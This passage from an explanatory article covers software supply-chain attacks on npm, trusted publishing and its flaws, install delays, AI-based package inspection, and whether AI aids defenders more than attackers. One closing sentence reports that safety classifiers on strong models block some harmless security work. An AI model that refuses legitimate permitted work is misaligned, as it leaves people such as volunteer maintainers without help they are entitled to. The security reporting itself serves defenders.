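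The main newer measure is trusted publishing, which replaces the long-lasting token stored in a maintainer's release system. Anyone who steals such a token can publish. Under trusted publishing, the maintainer registers a particular code repository and release pipeline in advance. npm then checks each request against this registration and issues a short-lived credential for that package alone, according to Datadog Security Labs. npm's owner, GitHub, has also limited tokens to seven days and made two-factor login mandatory. Such limits would have helped LiteLLM, whose attacker used a key that had been public for more than four months.

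Jeff Williams, a security specialist quoted by ReversingLabs, calls trusted publishing the biggest win but says these measures don't solve the problem of malicious insiders or compromised maintainers. Jia Tan would have passed every check, because Lasse Collin had given him the right to publish.

Attackers have also published malicious packages with valid provenance records, which are signed statements of which repository and pipeline produced a package. The poisoned TanStack packages of May 2026 had them. On 1 June, attackers used a compromised maintainer account to publish more than 30 Red Hat packages containing a worm that stole credentials. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* reports that the provenance was valid and that npm's trusted publishing accepted the packages. The attackers had put a false release process on temporary copies of the code, so the protections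 on the main copy didn't apply. The records were correct about where the packages came from, but a provenance record doesn't show whether the code is harmless or whether the project's owners wanted to release it.

Trusted publishing had a flaw of its own. The security company Bloom found that npm recognised a trusted repository by its name instead of its permanent ID, which left more than 1,500 packages open to attackers who hadn't stolen any credentials. GitHub fixed this on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom reported it (Adebayo, 2026, *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*). The packages had about 10 million downloads in total, or fewer than 7,000 each on average, so most were probably minor. Bloom sells security products, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but the flaw shows that a registry can bring back an old risk while removing another.

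Users can protect themselves by waiting before they install a new release, and since April 2026 npm has let them refuse versions below a minimum age. The poisoned versions of axios stayed up for just under three hours and LiteLLM's October release for under two, so a one-day wait would have avoided both. A one-day wait wouldn't have helped against the XZ attack, which went unnoticed for five weeks. Waiting also works only if somebody else examines the release in the meantime. Security companies do this automatically, as when 15 scanners ran Mythos 5's package.

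Waiting to install new versions also delays security fixes. The Hacker News advises companies to assume that attackers can exploit a newly published serious flaw within hours. A company could install fixes at once and delay everything else, but an attacker could then label a malicious release as an urgent fix.

npm also said in June that its next version would no longer run a package's installation scripts without permission. Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Attackers Are Targeting AI Coding Tools* (2026), which summarises a ten-month review by the security company Intel 471, describes how attackers had already found alternatives. Some malware ran when a developer opened the package's folder, and some only when an application loaded the package. The review still expects the new controls to make simple attacks less reliable. That should matter most for amateurs using somebody else's finished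 worm.

AI can also inspect packages for malicious code, though it can miss code that is disguised. In tests reported in *Lexo* (Lamprou, Dai and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o removed the malicious part of a package that had once stolen Bitcoin, but when the researchers disguised that part as an ordinary helper function, it copied it into the cleaned version. Newer models would probably do better, but attackers can also use them to improve the disguise.

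Lexo avoids this contest by rebuilding the package. It runs the original on many inputs, records the outputs and has a model write new code that behaves the same way. Hidden code that does nothing during these runs isn't copied, because it doesn't affect the outputs. Lexo correctly rebuilt 86 of 147 packages, for less than $0.10 each on average, and produced no replacement for the other 61. It works for packages that only calculate something, such as Ines's date formatter, but it wouldn't work for axios, because the recorded examples can't represent network communication, which is axios's whole purpose.

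### Does AI help defenders as much?

Defenders' advantage is clearest in finding software flaws. They can search their own code before releasing it, and one fix protects everybody who installs it. They have also had a head start, because Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to its strongest model in April 2026. It later announced a $35 million fund for open-source security (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). By August, OpenAI had used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 flaws that could give an attacker extra privileges in one operating system kernel, and two flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that could be combined into one attack.

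These numbers are counts of flaws found, and a flaw stays dangerous until somebody fixes it and users install the fix. Both steps depend on people who are often short of time. Attackers get in mostly through flaws that already have fixes, so finding more flaws may also help attackers if companies don't update faster. Nobody knows how many of the 400 flaws an attacker would otherwise have found.

Deception favours attackers more. An attacker pays only for the emails he sends and needs one success, while a defender has to check every email that arrives. Heiding and colleagues conclude in their preprint that language models increase attackers' incentives far more than they benefit defenders, but their own detection results make that conclusion less certain. At a hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent per email, UC San Diego Health could use AI to check the 15 million emails that get past its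 filter each month for $15,000, or about 65 cents per employee. False alarms would probably be a bigger obstacle than the price.

Defenders also have options that don't require better AI than the attacker's. A security key works equally well against a clumsy phishing email and a perfect one. But companies have to adopt security keys, and attackers can look for companies that haven't.

The restrictions on the strongest models keep many attackers out, but OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interfere with legitimate security work at launch, and Anthropic says the classifiers for Fable 5.1 still block some harmless uses. A volunteer like Ines, who may not qualify for vetted access, could check her package with an open-weight model instead, but it would be months behind the models that large companies use.
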